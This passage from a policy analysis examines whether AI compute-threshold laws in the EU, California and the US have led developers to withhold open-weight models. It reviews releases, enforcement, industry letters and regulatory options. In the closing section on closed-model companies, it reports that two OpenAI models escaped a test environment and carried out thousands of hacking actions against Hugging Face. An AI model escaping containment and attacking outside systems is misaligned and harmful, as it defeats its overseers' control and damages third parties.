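So nobody found out whether Meta would have stopped publishing. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published a month after sending its letter, was well below the bill's threshold, and every open-weight model published since is very probably below it too. The bill could still have affected companies that were planning larger models.

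President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed the threshold was Grok 3, which xAI released the following month.

### How an open model loses its exemptions in the EU

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP from some requirements. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, or an information pack for companies that build on their models. Developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

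The exemption for open-weight models does not apply above the compute threshold. The developer must produce the required documents, notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A model's licence matters as well as its training compute. The law firm Steptoe lists an open-source licence among the AI Office's conditions, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require payment or restrict use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3 would probably fail this condition even if Moonshot had trained it with less compute. According to Interconnected, companies can use K3 internally for free but must make a deal with Moonshot before selling it as a service.

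A closed model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as an open one, and closed models below that threshold do not qualify for the exemption for open models. The AI Act therefore gives developers a reason to keep their open models below the threshold, but little reason to close the ones above it. The main exception is that some duties, such as tracking incidents, are easier to carry out on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

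The duties began on August 2, 2025 for models new to the European market, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the enforcement date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be about $5 billion. A start-up with less than €500 million in turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. The procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines came into force later, on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

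On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not named them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Several Chinese developers could easily fit that description, but this is only a guess.

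Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative". He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission still prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which it calls the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It says the AI Office may use its formal powers where those dialogues fall short.

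Since then the Commission has publicly focused mainly on closed models. After a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents. It also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for the means to check such claims, including those about compute.

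### Signatures, refusals and licences

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and all six have published open-weight models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

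Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (*Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*). But the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it can comply with the AI Act in some other way. Meta has done so at least partly. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the training-data summary the Act requires for Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta put on the European market on April 8, 2026.

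The Chinese developers have said less. They are also not among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The article says that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet the full systemic-risk duties, but this is wrong because the threshold is based on training compute. Qwen3-235B has more than three times that many parameters, yet training it took about half the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

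It is unclear which developers have notified the Commission, or whether Moonshot has done so for Kimi K3. The Commission says on its enforcement page that most of the relevant developers have signed the code, but it does not name them.

Some developers have excluded Europeans by licence, but the compute threshold does not appear to be the reason. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Reports at the time linked this to data protection law. Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.2 that September, and for Llama 4 in April 2025, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. By the formula for training compute, the two Llama 4 models that Meta published took about 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, both far below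 the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which handled only text, took nearly four times the threshold, yet its licence had no such exclusion.

Tencent's November 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large also excluded the EU. Training the model, which has 52 billion active parameters, on 7 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the exclusion either.

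### Open releases on either side of 10^25 FLOP

Developers published several open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP before the EU's duties began. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July. Mistral published Mistral Large 2 the same month under a research-only licence. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and, with less confidence, that Mistral's took 2.1 × 10^25. Most of the leading open models of the following year and a half used less training compute, which a critic could attribute to the law.

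The move to mixtures of experts explains the drop better than the AI Act does, though. If developers had been limiting compute to stay below the threshold, many models would probably fall just below it, much as many French firms stop at 49 employees because extra duties start at 50. But the developers of the five leading open models from July 2025 to January 2026 could each have used at least 70% more compute without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, had already used a mixture of experts and about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

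DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, comes much closer. It has 49 billion active parameters, according to the blog Own Your Mind, and DeepSeek apparently trained it on about 32 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute, just below the threshold. A developer trying to stay under it might aim for such a figure but would have a risky margin, since reinforcement learning equal to 7% of the pretraining compute would push the total over. DeepSeek has not mentioned the threshold as a reason for the model's size.

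Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both very probably exceeded the European compute threshold. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by July 27, less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and released K3.1 Pro's in October, after the information requests had gone out. The K3.1 Pro release is the best single piece of evidence that the threshold does not stop open release, because all the duties applied and the Commission could enforce them. It is weaker evidence that a developer can comply and still publish, because Moonshot may have ignored the duties.

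Mistral would be a better test of that, as a French company that signed the code. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025 but published the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 in spring 2026. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog and not a strong source, the newer model is dense and has about 128 billion parameters. If so, it would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Without a token count, it is likely but not certain that the model passed the threshold. If it did, the release would show that a European company that signed the code could still publish weights above the threshold.

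#### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, three days after the European duties began. That model is below the compute threshold and the closed GPT-5 is above it, but OpenAI had kept its best models closed since long before any government set one. It said it designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, noting that it could not take the weights back. A company trying to minimise its European duties would have published before August 2, because models already on the market by then had two more years to comply.

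Later the same month, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which is above the compute threshold. xAI could probably claim the extra two years, because it had been offering models from the Grok-2 family as a product for about a year.

#### Meta's larger models

The clearest evidence of a withdrawal would be a developer that announced an open model above the threshold, never published it and blamed the law. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth fits part of this description. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, and has not published the weights. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that Meta had delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The timing of the European rules also counts against a legal explanation, because by delaying the model Meta lost the same two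 extra years to comply that OpenAI gave up.

Meta's next family of models began with a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said at launch that it hoped to open-source future versions, according to Fortune (2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse Spark, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. In early September it had not decided whether to open version 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

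On October 15 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agents, and kept the more capable Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "because of both safety and capabilities" the company would generally not open-source its most powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that the AI Act's exemption is based on the same distinction.

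That is Constantin's interpretation, and Wang did not mention the AI Act in explaining the choice. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the open model is below 10^25 FLOP because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, Meta has not published Muse Spark's parameter count or complete token count. If the open model is above that threshold, it gets no exemption and Constantin's explanation is wrong. If it is below, the exemption could explain only why Meta opened a small model, because Muse Wonder would have the same systemic-risk duties whether open or closed. Meta had not promised to open Muse Wonder, so there is no sign that it would have published the weights under a different law.

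### SB 53's first year

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and says much of it turns existing company practices into law. Brookings also says that no current model reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 does.

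SB 53 has applied to almost no open-weight models. Known open models are so far below its threshold of 10^26 FLOP that their size can't be explained by companies staying just under it to escape the law, which some observers worry will happen, according to Brookings. The law has no waiting period, and a developer can publish its transparency report on the same day as the weights, so it should add little delay beyond the time it takes to write the report.

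Grok 3 is the only case where a developer might be suspected of withholding weights to avoid a compute-threshold law. SB 53 took effect shortly before the deadline Elon Musk had set for publishing the model's weights, which are apparently still closed. That delay is consistent with avoiding the law, but Musk repeated his promise in February 2026, after the law had taken effect. xAI has not cited SB 53 as a reason, and the law would probably not even require a new report for the release. Musk has also missed many deadlines unrelated to regulation.

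Meanwhile, American companies kept releasing open-weight models during SB 53's first year. Krywko notes that Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. Meta followed with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon released Ergo in December. None of these models has a reliable compute estimate, so they don't show that open releases continued above the threshold.

### Whether any withdrawal can be traced to a threshold

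No withdrawal from release in these cases can be traced to a compute threshold. The table lists the main cases and how strong the evidence is that a threshold influenced each decision.

| Model and date | Training compute (FLOP) | What the developer did | Stated or reported reason | Evidence of a threshold's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 | Published, but excluded EU users | European regulation, given in 2024 for the planned multimodal models | None; both are below the line |
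| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Announced, not published | Disappointing progress | Very weak |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Published; kept GPT-5 closed | Designed to run on one chip | Very weak |
| Grok 2.5, August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 (estimate for Grok-2) | Published | None needed | Released above the EU line |
| Grok 3, promised for early 2026 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Not published | None given | Weak; timing only |
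| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 9.4 × 10^24, plus later training | Published | None given for its size | Weak; close to the EU line |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, spring 2026 | Probably above 10^25 | Published | None needed | Probably released above the EU line |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, July and October 2026 | About 1–3 × 10^25 | Published | None needed | Very probably released above the EU line |
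| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Unknown | Published; kept Muse Wonder closed | Safety and capabilities | Weak; an outlet's interpretation |

The simplest explanation is that open developers can do almost everything these laws require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose the evidence. The EU requires more, but developers do not need permission to publish, and the requirements for large models are much the same whether the weights are open or closed. If this explanation is right, the record provides some evidence about laws based on testing and disclosure, but poor evidence about a licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act or about safety standards that evaluators apply after removing a model's safeguards.

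Weak enforcement could also explain this record. The Commission could not penalise anyone until August 2026, and it then started by asking questions. A fine would be especially hard to collect from a Chinese start-up with no offices in Europe. California is still deciding basic matters, including how detailed the published safety frameworks should be and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, which companies its law should apply to. If developers have published models above the European threshold because they do not expect a penalty, their behaviour could change after the first large fine.

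Mistral and Moonshot may help to show whether light duties or weak enforcement better explains the open releases. Mistral has its head office within the Commission's reach and has made a promise, so light duties are the more plausible explanation for its release. Moonshot has no head office within reach and has made no such promise, so weak enforcement could explain its releases equally well. An order against either company over an open model would be better evidence than another year of releases, particularly if Mistral kept releasing models afterwards.

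Some withdrawals would also go unnoticed, because a company that drops an open model at the planning stage has no reason to announce it, and its lawyers may advise against explaining why. Behemoth and Grok 3 attract attention only because their developers talked about them early. Moonshot, Mistral, Meta and Amazon all published large models in 2026, which rules out a general retreat from open release, but a few developers may have quietly chosen to train something smaller.

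## What developers have asked for, and which exemptions they have won

The largest public campaign for open-weight models in 2026 concerned a possible ban on Chinese models, not compute thresholds. In late July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers, and a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

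### The open-weights letter

The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that a developer cannot control its weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

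The letter does not mention compute thresholds, any particular bill or an exemption from safety testing. The signatories support "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", so a company could sign the letter and also support the FRONTIER Act. But they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would apply before any harm had occurred.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort behind the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft shepherded it, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Meta had launched its closed Muse Spark in April. Willison reported 235 signatories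 on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the first weekend, after their absence had become the main story about it. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI did not have to change its position much to sign, because its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and had called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. Signing did not oblige OpenAI or Google to publish anything, and both still keep their best models closed. The signatures show that most of the industry opposes a ban, but they are poor evidence of which safety duties those companies would accept.

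### Why Anthropic did not sign

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 27 statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, since developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights. But he says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

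Amodei instead supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks testing should settle whether open models carry extra risk. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open releases safer.

He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

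Mike Masnick complains on Techdirt that these conditions come close to a ban, and his objections are mainly about distillation and testing. He argues that safety tests would catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. This is a good objection if the worry is misuse, but Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown is his other fear, about China. Distillation lets Chinese developers get better models out of the few chips they have, and a safety test would not stop the Chinese army from using those models.

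A crackdown on distillation could still hurt open developers who haven't copied anyone else's models. Advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that companies had developed independently. Moonshot distilled K3 from nine of its own teacher models, and the published weights alone would probably not prove whose outputs a model had learned from. A developer might therefore have to hand over its training records to clear itself.

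Masnick objects that mandatory testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. If the required tests cost $2 million per model, they would take 0.2% of a $1 billion AI budget, but they would add about 11% to the $17.5 million that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs at the chip price assumed earlier. They would also cost nearly six times what the startup in the earlier example spent on fine-tuning for legal documents. Amodei praises proposals that would exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia", but a startup's version of K3 is about as capable as K3. Masnick would be largely right about the companies that build on open models if every fine-tuned version needed its own test, but if only the original developer had to test, anyone able to train such a model could afford it.

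Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. Until there is such an agreement, an American testing law would most burden American open developers such as Amazon and Meta, which currently trail the Chinese ones.

### The White House exemption

In June President Trump ordered his administration to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials previewed it for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model,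 keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

The framework has no compute threshold, so an open developer could not escape it by training a smaller model. Instead, the word "closed" in the definition protects open developers. The framework also reportedly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". That sentence adds little protection, since the government could hardly restrict a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. It would not stop officials from requesting a review before publication.

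Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same August 4 meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing Wired, reported that by August 13 the White House was preparing to include open models that reached frontier-level capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the exemption survived.

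*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to models made by US companies. Chinese models are outside the framework anyway, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He regards restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight.

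The exemption still drew criticism. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Two weeks earlier he had told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, so he evidently wants neither outcome. MacCarthy (2026) objects in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review leaves out both the Chinese models that American companies use and the American models from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.

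The exemption saves an open developer 30 days and also spares it a review in which officials could ask for changes. The government showed in June that it can do more than ask, when it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. But a developer might welcome a review that it could point to later if someone misused its model. Fortune reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

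Congress has so far done more to promote open models than to exempt them from safety rules. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such a law could coexist with one that required Amazon to test Ergo. The companies do not seem to think the matter is settled. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights.

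### Ways to protect open release

Lawmakers can protect open developers in several ways, which help different companies. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and counts the compute used to train a base model toward the total for any fine-tuned version. A company the size of Amazon publishes a model above the threshold. So does a lab that has no revenue and spends $2 billion of its investors' money on AI each year. A five-person startup fine-tunes Kimi K3 and sells access to its version without publishing the weights.

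| Protection | Large company | Lab without revenue | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption for open weights | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, because its own version is closed |
| Threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP | Exempt for now | Exempt for now | Exempt for now |
| Revenue test of $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Spending test of $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Capability test | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Probably the same result as K3 |
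| Duties limited to what a company controls | Covered, except for other people's copies | Covered, except for other people's copies | Covered for its own product |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A full exemption is the simplest protection, but it leaves the most risk uncovered because it removes testing from models that cannot be recalled once released. It also gives a developer whose model fails a safety test an incentive to publish the weights, since the test would then no longer apply. Amodei and MacCarthy both want testing to cover open models. As the table shows, a full exemption would not protect the many startups that build closed products on open models unless the law also stopped counting inherited compute.

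Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would very probably exempt every open model published so far. It would also miss any model that reaches dangerous abilities with less compute, and open developers usually catch up by using less compute. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Lifland and colleagues worry that even a 10^25 threshold would miss too much, so they would presumably object more strongly to 10^26. Sacks, by contrast, complains that 10^25 would cover too much.

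A revenue or spending test exempts startups more directly, but it suits open models less well than closed ones. A small company with a closed model can serve only as many people as its servers can handle, which limits the harm the model can do. Publishing the weights removes that limit. A lab of 50 people could release a dangerous model worldwide and still fall below every size threshold in the current bills.

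#### Testing capability instead of compute

A capability test would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, whatever their size. Both Amodei's proposal and the White House framework take this approach. But a developer might spend $30 million on training before learning whether the law applied.

Secrecy makes this worse, because the executive order says the process for measuring a model's hacking ability will be classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under President George W. Bush, said nobody really understands what will put a model "in the penalty box". A large company with closed models can ask officials informally and wait for an answer, which would be harder for an open developer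 planning a release date. A volunteer group might not know whom to ask.

Lawmakers could combine the two tests by requiring a capability test only for models above a compute threshold, and imposing heavier duties only on those that showed dangerous capabilities. A dangerous model trained with less compute would escape testing unless a regulator could order a test when it had evidence of danger. But most open developers would know in advance that the law did not apply to them, and the rest would face the heavier duties only if their models showed dangerous capabilities. Of the options here, this one seems to leave the least risk uncovered for the burden it imposes.

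#### A safe harbour in exchange for releases

The leading American developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Competitors who cooperate can be sued for collusion, so the developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would give them a safe harbour, which is protection from legal liability for companies that meet certain conditions. They would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect them from AI safety law.

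Unlike the other options, this one might produce releases that would not otherwise happen. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Its proposal would also keep a safety check before publication, though it is unclear whether evaluators would remove the model's safeguards before testing it. If they did, and the model failed, the company could keep its weights closed without breaking its promise. A company could also decline the bargain, and Chinese developers would not be part of it.

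OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to dislike the terms, which would require them to give away models that compete with their own older products and let other companies train on the outputs freely. Critics of market concentration might object that the plan lets the three or four strongest competitors work together. The range of topics those companies could discuss as security matters would be very important.

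#### What open-source developers won in California

Open-source developers had their clearest recent success with a law outside AI safety. In 2025 California required operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to applications. Apple or Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some with no central user accounts. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how developers explained the problem to legislators, who then revised the text to exempt anyone distributing an operating system or application under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The revision also clarified that the law did not apply to people who only contribute components. Colorado took a similar approach.

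Slater argues that a developer's duties should depend on what the developer knows and controls, but he does not conclude that lawmakers should exempt open software from regulation. Under this approach, AI laws would still require frameworks, audits and tests before publication, but would not require developers to monitor or repair other people's copies. SB 1047's drafters had already moved in that direction when they narrowed its shutdown duty.

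Copying the California exemption into an AI law would be a mistake. A volunteer who distributes Linux cannot easily build an age-checking system, but Amazon can test a model before publishing it. An exemption based on the licence would cover both. A company could also qualify by changing a few lines of its licence, without making its model any safer. The narrower approach leaves one risk uncovered, because nobody has a duty after release to stop a dangerous copy that a user is running privately. People who think some models should never be public will object to that, but no duty on the original developer could remove the risk once the weights were public.

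None of these campaigns has won an exemption for large open models in the main AI safety laws. The EU's relief ends at 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 applies equally to open and closed models. Only the White House exemption covered the most capable American open models, and officials began reconsidering it on the day they announced it.

### Whether closed-model companies gain from strict rules

Sacks and other critics say that companies such as Anthropic want rules that protect them from competitors. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In November, Stokel-Walker made the charge more generally in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026), pointing out that the big American labs were warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage.

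Companies that sell access to closed models do have an interest in limiting open ones, because they lose customers when a similar model is free to download. Anthropic has a particular grievance because the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. The Next Web also noted an awkward change in Anthropic's emphasis. In June, when the government was restricting Anthropic's own models, the company insisted that restrictions punish defenders rather than adversaries, which is close to what the letter's signatories said in July.

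The signatories have financial interests too. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios points out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers on which people run open models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather not pay for closed models. A financial interest alone doesn't discredit an argument, since almost everyone in this debate has one.

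Anthropic appears to have taken some positions that would cost it money. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models although, by his own account, it would have protected American companies from competition. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue companies for violations, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Of the current federal drafts, the one Anthropic circulated is the easiest for an open developer to satisfy. This record does not fit a plan to eliminate open models through regulation. The distillation crackdown, however, closely matches Anthropic's commercial interest and deserves more suspicion than the testing proposal.

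A rule can favour large companies even if its supporters are sincere, because large companies can bear a fixed cost more easily. An article in Fortune replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation, the model for the regulator that Anthropic has proposed, is a good example, but two companies build most large airliners, partly because of regulation. The example suggests that safety rules need not ruin the AI industry, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't concentrate it in a few companies.

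The safety case for covering open models does not depend on who makes it. In July two of OpenAI's closed models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. Later that month Hugging Face was among the first to sign the letter, and the signatories can cite the attack as proof that closed models are not inherently safe. Amodei's supporters can reply that OpenAI could at least shut its models down, and that open models with similar abilities will probably appear within months.

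Whether wide access to a model helps attackers or defenders more may depend on the kind of attack. A software company with a capable model can sometimes find and fix a flaw in a day, so wide access could plausibly help defenders of computer systems. No hospital can respond to a new virus that fast. The case for a strict test is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. A strict biology test would cover the danger that worries Amodei most, and open developers could probably pass it by filtering their training data. They would find a strict hacking test much harder to pass.

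## What a threshold would not stop, and other reasons to keep weights closed

An American compute threshold could bind Amazon and Meta and still leave the strongest open-weight models available, because most of them come from China. Companies also keep their best models closed for commercial, security and safety reasons, so a threshold will not be the reason for every model kept closed while it is in force.

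### Developers that publish from China

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 can apply to foreign companies, but collecting a fine from one is hard. A Chinese developer with no American office or bank account can ignore an American judgment. The authorities can only target what the company has in the United States, such as customers, payments and cloud accounts. That gives them some leverage over Moonshot if it wants to sell to Americans, but very little over a lab that only gives its weights away.

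Z.ai has already faced a heavier penalty than most fines. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which stops American firms from selling it controlled technology without a licence. Z.ai has since published GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and, in August 2026, GLM-5.3. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), US government testers found GLM-5.3 better at hacking than any other open-weight model they had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. In Anthropic's tests it completed 50 of 410 attempts to exploit software flaws, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison with a fine is imperfect, because the listing was meant to deny Z.ai technology, not to stop it publishing, but a fine that Z.ai need not pay seems unlikely to have worked better.

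The Chinese government could stop these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed their release. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and they undercut the high prices of American models. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might lead the government to restrict releases, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

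Two months later, Beijing moved a little in that direction when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The controls would cover models sent abroad for others to run, but not access through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

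The draft therefore seems to require permission for some new releases but not to restrict weights that are already published. If officials read "finding software flaws" broadly, the rule would cover most leading Chinese models, because a strong programming model can usually find flaws too. Their developers could then sell Americans access without a licence but would need one to give them the weights. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing in 2027, this rule would be a more likely cause than anything passed in Washington.

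### Downloaded copies, download sites and cloud hosts

No new law can retrieve the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Congress could ban federal agencies or contractors from using them, and large companies would mostly obey, but a criminal with a copy would not.

Download sites are easier to regulate. Hugging Face is an American company, and a court could order it to remove a model, but anyone could still get the same files from Alibaba's site, ModelScope, or from other users. In 2023 Mistral released its first model through a torrent link, which lets people download a file from one another without a central site. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for casual users to find, but would hardly delay anyone determined to get it.

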